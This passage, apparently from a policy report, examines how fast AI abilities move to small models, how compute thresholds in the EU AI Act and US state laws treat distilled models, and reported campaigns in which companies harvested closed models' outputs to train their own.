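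The second question needs a rate. One way to get it is to measure algorithmic progress, meaning how much less compute developers need each year to train a model that performs equally well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each training token count for more as the years pass:

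$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress fitted to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of 2.8 times a year, or between 1.8 and 5.3 times across the range.

Their estimate covers only the main training run, so it leaves out fine-tuning and chain of thought, and therefore most of the ways small models acquired the abilities described above. The research organisation Epoch AI has since made a higher estimate from scores on a range of benchmarks, which do reflect such improvements. It found that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, halving every 4.6 months.

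Both figures assume that progress helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements one at a time from small models and measuring how much compute each had saved. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that progress between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale.

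The researchers attribute most of the difference to two changes that save more compute as models get bigger. The larger was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. When the researchers extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the savings they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

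"Small" here refers to training compute, so this result does not mean that models with few parameters have gained little from better algorithms. A model with few parameters, such as Llama 3 8B, can still take a lot of compute to train, so its developer gets most of the benefit of methods that work best at scale. The result is bad news mainly for people who want to train a model from scratch on a small budget.

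It is also uncertain whether small training runs must always improve slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scales because they were working at large scales. If so, research aimed at small training runs might speed up progress there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates algorithmic progress, notes that its main model assumes equal gains at every scale, and leaves measuring any difference to future work.

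### The densing law

A second way to get a rate is to follow parameters instead of compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's "capability density" as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

where N is its number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need for the same test scores. A 4B model that performs like a 12B reference model has a density of 3. The researchers estimated N̂ in two steps, first from size to loss and then from loss to scores, because their own small models scored at chance on most of the tests.

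They found that the highest density among open models grew exponentially. The first LLaMA, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of late 2024 reached about 3. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls almost elevenfold each year.

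This rate warrants caution for several reasons. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth to more and better training text. Llama 3 trained on about ten times as many tokens as the first LLaMA, so parameter counts can fall much faster than training compute. The five benchmarks are old and popular, and the researchers acknowledge that some developers tune their models to such tests or let test-like questions into the training data. The researchers also belong to the team behind the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest on their chart.

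The law covers only base models, before any fine-tuning, so it leaves out distillation on reasoning traces. Xiao and colleagues did examine about six models made by shrinking or distilling a larger one, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the original. They suspect the others were not trained for long enough. The growth in density up to 2024 therefore came mainly from better ordinary training.

Factual knowledge shows no sign of such a trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* asked models 1,311 factual questions, such as what year a museum was founded. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the measured gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The law may still hold for reasoning or programming, but forecasters can't apply it to abilities that depend on rare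 facts.

### The delay in practice

Epoch AI measured the delay directly by comparing the dates on which different kinds of model reached the same scores. In August 2025, it found that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The models had up to about 33 billion parameters, so many were larger than the small models discussed here.

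The data behind this estimate also includes an 8B Qwen3 model that DeepSeek distilled from an updated R1 in May 2025. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, 74% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 42 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60%, 74% and 43 about eight months earlier. An 8B model can therefore have about the same delay on these tests as models four times its size. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in ordinary use may be longer.

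Epoch AI also tracks the strongest open-weight models of any size, most of them far too large for a home computer. It compares them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag behind the best closed models at three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it puts the lag at four months and 8 points.

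The lag varies by ability. In hacking and other cyber skills, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for earlier models. By Epoch AI's measure, however, the general lag has widened slightly.

These delays are much shorter than the rates above might suggest because the open-weight lag compares large models with other large models, and the graphics-card figure compares each small model with whichever leading model it matches. Neither measures how long a particular ability takes to reach a model of a chosen size.

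### A projection at different rates

Suppose that a new ability first appears in December 2026, in a model with 1 trillion parameters and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. When will 10 billion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP be enough? Both models train on about 17 trillion tokens, so parameters and compute both have to fall by a factor of 100. If the requirement halves every T months, this takes

$$t = T \log_2 100 \approx 6.64\,T$$

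| Source of the rate | What falls | Time to halve | Time to fall 100-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densing law | parameters | 3.5 months | 23 months | November 2028 |
| Epoch AI, from benchmarks | training compute | 4.6 months | 31 months | July 2029 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | training compute | 8 months | 53 months | May 2031 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | training compute | 14 months | 93 months | September 2034 |
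| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | training compute | over 20 months | over 11 years | after 2037 |

The fast rate in the first row and the slow rate in the fourth give dates almost six years apart. The last row is probably too pessimistic for this case, because 10²⁴ FLOP is far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues measured.

Some abilities have moved to small models faster than any of these rates. DeepSeek released the 671B R1 in January 2025, and by November the 1.5B VibeThinker scored higher in three mathematics competitions. This 447-fold reduction in parameters took ten months, whereas the densing law would have predicted about 31. Even counting only the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses for each token, the number of parameters needed halved every 2.2 months.

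However, forecasters should not simply extend this rate. The first model to show an ability is seldom the smallest that could have learned it, so part of the early fall comes from people trying smaller models for the first time. Competition mathematics is also close to an ideal case, because a program can check the answers and the problems require few facts. For rare facts, the requirement hardly falls at all. The projection therefore depends more on the kind of ability than on which published average the forecaster chooses.

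### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

Some researchers expect the whole gap between cheap and expensive models to close. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarizes the argument of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson. They compare a "meek" model, whose training budget stays at $1,000, with a leading model whose budget starts there and grows 3.6-fold a year. Better hardware and algorithms help both. Each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the leading model pulls ahead at first but eventually has little left to gain, while the meek model keeps improving.

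The argument can be worked through with round numbers. Let the part of the loss that training can still remove fall as

$$L_{\text{removable}} = C^{-\alpha}$$

with C equal to 1 at the start and α set to 0.15. Hardware that doubles in two years and algorithms that double in eight months together make the meek model's effective compute grow fourfold a year. The leading model's effective compute grows 14.4-fold.

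| Years | Leading model's budget advantage | Meek model's removable loss | Leading model's removable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 47 times | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 600 times | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 370,000 times | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years, then shrinks even though the difference in spending keeps growing. If this is right, no company can keep a large lead just by spending more.

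The weakest assumption is that better algorithms help everyone equally. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, with other researchers, also found that small training runs had gained less than a hundredfold in efficiency from better algorithms over eleven years. If the meek model's algorithms improve at that slower rate, the gap after ten years is 0.30 instead of 0.11. The gap still shrinks eventually, but it peaks later and its peak is nearly twice as large.

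A small gap in loss can also mean a large difference in ability. In the APPS forecast, the 70B Llama 2's loss was only 0.15 above the level at which programming would appear. On long tasks, a slightly lower error rate per step can separate a model that usually finishes from one that hardly ever does. Gundlach and colleagues point out that small advantages can be decisive in competitive settings. They are unsure whether their model holds once AI systems learn from synthetic data or data they choose themselves, rather than text written by people.

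The evidence that cheap models are catching up comes largely from benchmarks, which have a maximum score. Once the best models are near that maximum, the gap between them and cheaper models can only shrink. Distillation also helps much more on some benchmarks than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Qwen models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models with several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on mathematics. It suggests that the gain across a broad set of abilities is equivalent to several times more pretraining compute. Its author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same range of abilities.

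Meanwhile, the best models keep improving. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. So a small model that matches the best model of a year ago is still well behind today's best. Open-weight models in general have stayed three or four months behind, with no sign yet of the convergence the MIT researchers predict.

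A fixed ability can still spread, though, if small models stay a constant lag behind the leading ones. If a certain level of programming skill is dangerous, it remains dangerous when the leading models improve. The relative gap matters for competition between companies and for defenders who can use the newest models, but how widely an ability is available depends on the smallest scale sufficient for it.

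### What to include in a forecast

A forecast based on scale should give two estimates, each with a range. The first is the scale at which the ability will appear in the leading models, for a stated model family and type of prompting. The second is the smallest scale that will be sufficient at one or more later dates, under both a fast and a slow rate of decline. If the ability needs many rare facts, the forecaster should add a case in which the model can search for them, because without search the smallest sufficient scale may hardly fall.

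Forecasts should list parameters and training compute separately. Parameters determine what hardware can run the model, while training compute determines who can afford to train it, and the two can fall at different rates. The compute used per answer also matters for models that reason at length. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a 3B model that writes 60,000 tokens uses 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than the 2.5 × 10¹⁴ used by a 175B model that answers in 700 tokens. Even so, the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports, but cheaper hardware and economic forces account for part of that.

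The most informative addition would be tests of small models after fine-tuning. Prompted scores can miss most of what a model is able to learn, as they did in the customer-service tests by Hu and colleagues. An evaluator could test a new ability as follows:

- Choose open models of several sizes, for example 1B, 4B and 8B, including at least one with strong earlier training in the subject.
- Fine-tune each on increasing numbers of the best available traces, both long and short, since very small models sometimes learn better from short ones.
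- Where a program can check the answers, continue with reinforcement learning.
- Test on tasks written after the models were trained, and on related tasks that the traces do not cover.
- Repeat the tests as better base models and teachers come out.

Such tests can be quick, since fine-tuning on a thousand traces takes less than an hour, though collecting good traces for a new ability may take much longer. A success shows that the ability needs a model no larger than the one tested. A failure is weaker evidence about scale because it may be due to the traces or the base model, as it was with the older Qwen model that Ye and colleagues trained.

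## What the transfers mean for legal thresholds on training compute

Several laws give developers extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold, which lawmakers have to set before they know what small models will learn to do. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California, New York and Illinois. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stays below both thresholds, even when the total includes the compute used to train R1.

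### The rules in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Compute that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | everything meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | in force since January 2026 |
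| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | same as California | takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | same as California | takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if, as a rough criterion, the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

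The three American states use almost the same definitions. California's appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and Illinois's in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a short report when it releases such a model. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

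All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one from a frontier model. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it can do. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents with smaller models but do not require it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, but those laws stand until Congress or a court acts, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

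### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also applied to any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation", if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

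The law no longer includes the second kind. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments that aligned the act with California's, and Cooley confirms that they removed both the distillation clause and the cost test. The replacement text defines a frontier model by its compute alone (New York State Senate, 2026). RAISE as amended therefore covers a distilled model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

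The clause would not have covered most of the small models described so far. If a rented GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train a 33B model on 18 trillion tokens. Training a 7B model on the same text would cost a little over $1 million. In effect, the clause set a second compute threshold for distilled models, about thirty times lower than the main one.

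Other parts of the definition narrowed it further. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which is hard to judge when a student nearly matches its teacher in mathematics but falls far behind in science. The technique had to be "supervised learning", a doubtful description of on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the training text. The duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $10 million distilling another company's model would have had none.

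### The compute behind one distilled model

DeepSeek's distilled 7B model is a useful test of the counting rules because it involves each kind of compute that a rule might include. The estimates below use C ≈ 6ND for training and two operations per parameter per token for generating text.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's training of the student | 6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ |
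| Fine-tuning on R1's text | 6 × 7.6 billion × 4 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| R1's writing of that text | 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| R1's main training run | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| R1's reinforcement learning | one-fifth of the main run | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |

R1's compute depends on the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token, not its full size. The last row is based on an essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, who estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used one-fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. The total of 4 billion tokens is based on an assumed average of 5,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 training examples.

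Depending on what a rule includes, the total ranges over four orders of magnitude:

| Counting rule | Total FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| Student's training and fine-tuning (the three states) | 8.2 × 10²³ | 8% | 0.8% |
| The same, plus the teacher's writing (EU) | 8.2 × 10²³ | 8% | 0.8% |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% | 4.8% |

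The total would stay well below 10²⁵ FLOP even if the inputs were wrong by a fair amount. DeepSeek discarded many of R1's solutions, but even if it threw away nine out of ten, generating them all took only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Two or three passes over the training text would add less than that. Alibaba's extra mathematical training would add about 5% if it used a trillion tokens. R1 also had its own reinforcement learning after R1-Zero's, and counting another fifth for that brings the most inclusive total to 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

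DeepSeek's fine-tuning also fell far below the European criterion for modifications, which is one-third of the original model's training compute. It used about 1/4,500 of the student's original training compute, yet it produced a model that far outscored GPT-4o in competition mathematics.

R1 was already below both thresholds, so distillation did not move an ability from above a threshold to below it. Distillation gets around the law only when the teacher is above the threshold. If R1 had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it would have been a frontier model in all three states, while the 7B student would still have counted as 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 240 times less.

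Even then, the state laws would cover a company that distilled its own large model. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it has to report regularly on the risks of using the teacher internally. But it could release the student without the report that a frontier model requires. A different company that trained a student on the teacher's answers would have no duties under these laws.

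### Criticism of the thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Cohere summarised for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argued that thresholds assume more compute makes a model more capable and greater capability makes it riskier, and that both links are weak. Better data, distillation and chain of thought raise ability without much more compute. Risk also depends on what a model has learned from its data, how people use it and what safety training it has had. A threshold may therefore lead regulators to examine harmless large models while more capable small ones go unexamined. It also gives developers a reason to limit training compute instead of making the model safer.

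Cohere's main evidence is that small models often beat larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But the laws' thresholds are based on compute. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only five times as much as Llama 3 8B's. The example still supports Hooker's point, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Cohere also builds models that such laws might cover, so it has an interest in the outcome.

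The essay by the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, from 2025, concentrates on compute that the rules leave out or weigh wrongly. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, so it hardly mattered how they treated the rest. Since then the remainder has become more important in several ways:

- *Reasoning training.* OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, from which it was probably made. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A rule that simply adds up operations registers this as a small change.
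- *Distillation.* The compute comes from three places: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's processing of text for the student. Policies typically count only the first. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of its training compute.
- *Synthetic data.* Generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. The EU rule covers this, but the revoked American order did not.
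- *Reward models.* No current rule counts the compute for the models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data made no difference for DeepSeek's 7B student, because generating the teacher's text took less than 0.1% of the total, but it could determine whether a model trained like phi-4 crosses a threshold. For example, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and a quarter of that amount to generate synthetic data would total about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

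All these counts exclude compute used after training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that using ten times more compute on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pretraining. When DeepSeek's 7B student took a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, none of the extra compute counted towards a threshold. Developers can also train the next model on answers produced with extra compute. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to make training data for its successor, o3. The EU rule would count the compute used to make that data, but the wording of the state laws leaves it unclear whether they would.

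Any count is also hard to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. No authority has independent technical means to detect whether a developer has stayed under a limit by using distillation or by splitting its training across several providers. Chips that count their own operations might help detect split training, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to deploy widely.

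### The defence

Supporters of thresholds agree with much of this, but they propose a more modest use for them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the same case. Compute correlates with ability across large general-purpose models, and it has practical advantages that other measures lack. A developer can estimate it before training begins, since it has to reserve the hardware. An outsider can check it afterwards, at least roughly, from cloud companies' billing records. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, because 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million at the prices assumed above.

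On this view, a threshold concerns the scale at which an ability first appears. The companies that spend the most on training will probably be the first to encounter a new dangerous ability, and the law requires them to look for it and report what goes wrong. The threshold has not failed if the smallest scale sufficient for the ability later falls below it, because by then regulators and defenders know about the ability. The critics at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also expect new abilities to keep arising in the models with the highest spending on compute.

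The record only partly supports the idea that a compute threshold catches abilities when they first appear. Every ability in the 2022 table first appeared below 10²⁵ FLOP, although none was especially dangerous, and the thresholds came later. Long reasoning is a better test. OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length, in September 2024. No known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its article, after the 2023 order was revoked, so o1 was apparently below the line that three states have since adopted. It was probably above the European line, which GPT-4 had already passed. A threshold meant to catch first appearances therefore has to be close to the compute used for the leading models of its day, and 10²⁶ was too high for that in 2024. The threshold is better placed now. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations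 on Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models exceed it today, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The advance notice is also short. R1 came out four months after o1 and used perhaps a tenth of the compute, and open-weight models still usually trail closed ones by a few months.

If the threshold is only a first filter, a second stage of testing can clear the harmless models it catches. But dangerous models that the filter misses never reach that stage. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate models below the threshold, but the state definitions have no equivalent provision.

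### What could replace or supplement them

Critics and supporters both discuss remedies, and DeepSeek's 7B student shows how far each would reach:

| Remedy | Would it cover the 7B student? | What it misses | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the teacher's compute | no | students of efficient teachers | tracing every teacher |
| Test abilities | only if it reaches the tested level | abilities that nobody tests for or brings out | expensive tests on many models |
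| Duties by revenue or spending | only if a large company made it and all its models count | small companies, universities | large companies with harmless models |
| Lower the threshold | yes, below 8.2 × 10²³ | models trained with less | hundreds of ordinary models |

**Counting the teacher's compute.** A general rule could add a share w of the teacher's training compute to the student's total:

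$$C_{\text{counted}} = C_{\text{student}} + C_{\text{text}} + w\,C_{\text{teacher}}$$

The current rules count none of a teacher's training compute toward its student's total (w = 0). If they counted all of it (w = 1), the 7B student would have exceeded the European threshold only if its teacher had taken more than 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, over twice as much as R1. A full count could also cover trivial cases. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 26 minutes on traces from Google's Gemini, and all of Gemini's training compute would count toward that model. They could not calculate the total, because Google does not publish Gemini's training compute.

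Dividing the teacher's compute among its students avoids the overcount but creates another loophole. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six models, so each would be assigned a sixth of R1's compute, and the 7B student's total would fall from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could lower the figure further by making more students. The teacher's compute is also not a good guide to what the student has learned. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the strongest teacher did not produce the best student, yet its student would have had one of the highest compute totals.

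New York's original clause avoided the arithmetic because it depended only on whether the teacher was above the line. This approach is probably more workable, but it needs a cost limit low enough to include small models and high enough to exclude a 26-minute experiment. It would also have missed every model distilled from R1, because R1 itself was below the line.

Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and being small would not exempt a model that passed one. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists several difficulties. There is no standard method for testing, and small changes in a prompt can alter the result. Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Developers can train a model to do well or badly on a known test. A company also learns whether the law covers its model only after paying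 to train it.

Small models make two of these problems worse. There are far more small models than large ones, often from developers who could not afford expert testing for biological or cyber risks. And a test that only prompts a small model can miss what it would do after cheap further training. A test of an open-weight model would therefore have to include fine-tuning, which raises the cost, and someone else might still find better training data. So testing works best as a second stage, for a limited number of models selected by some other method.

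Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggest regulating organisations, which would avoid disputes about how to count compute. The state laws already use revenue, but only to narrow the group of companies that exceed the compute threshold, so a company with $10 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under them. The draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of the US House introduced in June 2026, defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Independent organisations certified by a federal agency would audit them.

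If such duties applied to all of a company's models, they would cover the small ones that Google or Alibaba distil from their own large models, closing the gap for a student released without a report. The duties would still not cover a start-up with little revenue or a university such as MBZUAI. New York's original law used spending on compute instead of revenue, which covers a well-funded start-up before it has customers but misses anyone who gets an ability cheaply, as distillation allows. Both tests select for developers that can afford to comply, so they are a fair way to assign paperwork but do a poor job of finding dangerous models.

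The Institute for Law & AI suggests a safety margin for improvements after training, equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A 30-fold margin would lower the European threshold to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cover the 7B student, and the American threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover R1 but not the student. Lower thresholds would also cover many more models. More than 200 had already passed 10²³ FLOP when the Institute wrote, and it considered a lower threshold unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. Since the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, the threshold would have to fall with it and would eventually cover ordinary computing.

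A lower threshold is easier to justify for a single field, because specialised models can be risky at a small fraction of the compute used to train a leading language model. The 2023 order set such a threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained "primarily" on biological data. However, regulators would have to verify how much biological data a developer used, and the rule would not cover a general model that had also learned biology.

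Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, since the number of models above 10²⁵ keeps growing. A higher threshold would keep the list of covered models short and focus attention on the models in which abilities first appear, but it would leave more of the models that gain those abilities later outside the law. A single threshold cannot both keep that focus and cover the later models, so a legislature that wants both needs a high threshold for the leading developers and a separate rule, based on tested abilities or on a particular field, for models below it.

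California will have to consider the question first. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. According to the copy in AGORA, the department must weigh factors including whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests or a count of the teacher's compute. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold as the leading models grow. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require additional legislation.

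## Copying closed models through their public interfaces

A company can train a student model on the answers a rival sells from its closed model, without seeing that model's parameters. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese companies of collecting such answers on a huge scale. The US government backs the accusations, and the Chinese government rejects them. The number of answers the companies collected is easier to estimate than how much those answers helped.

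### Why selling access also supplies training data

Customers can use the answers they buy from a closed model to train models of their own. The developer can forbid this in its terms of service, but a single request for a worked solution looks much the same whether the customer wants to use the solution or is collecting thousands like it as training data.

Buying a model's answers also costs much less than training the model. DeepSeek trained its six student models on roughly 4 billion tokens of text generated by R1. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, that much text from a closed model would cost $80,000. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $5.6 million at the GPU prices assumed for New York's distillation clause, excluding the research that came before it.

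Developers guard reasoning traces more closely than answers, because a student model can learn from a trace how to reach the result. Most now show customers only a summary. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, suggests that fear of distillation is why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces. Academics also lost a source of data that Muennighoff and colleagues had relied on.

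Two companies have tested how much it protects their models to show summaries instead of full traces. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the same base model on either raw traces or summaries with final answers, and that the raw traces generally led to higher scores on cybersecurity tests. How much a student learns from summaries depends on what it could do before training. If Anthropic's student had already scored 70%, the summaries would have added only 1.8 points.

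### The campaigns that developers have reported

Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects. Some of the resemblance between the two companies' models may instead come from OpenAI answers on web pages in DeepSeek's training text.

More accusations followed in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes Google's report of a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini and OpenAI's memo to Congress complaining about DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts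 at once.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the figures again and named seven companies. Anthropic gives no count for the seventh, SenseTime, which had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

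| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) | reasoning on long tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) | reasoning, tool use, programming |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | reasoning, grading of answers |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | programming, tool use |
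| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | cleaned-up reasoning traces, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | training data from its own users' sessions |

These are all minimum figures covering periods of different lengths. Alibaba's total is twelve times DeepSeek's, but it covers three months. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges per day and DeepSeek about 860,000.

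The companies also used their exchanges with Claude for more than generating training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean traces it had already collected. DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it score answers against written criteria. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks it wanted so it could teach its own models to avoid censored topics. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

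The companies wanted the newest abilities. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu targeted cyber skills in particular. It collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's best model and had Claude grade them.

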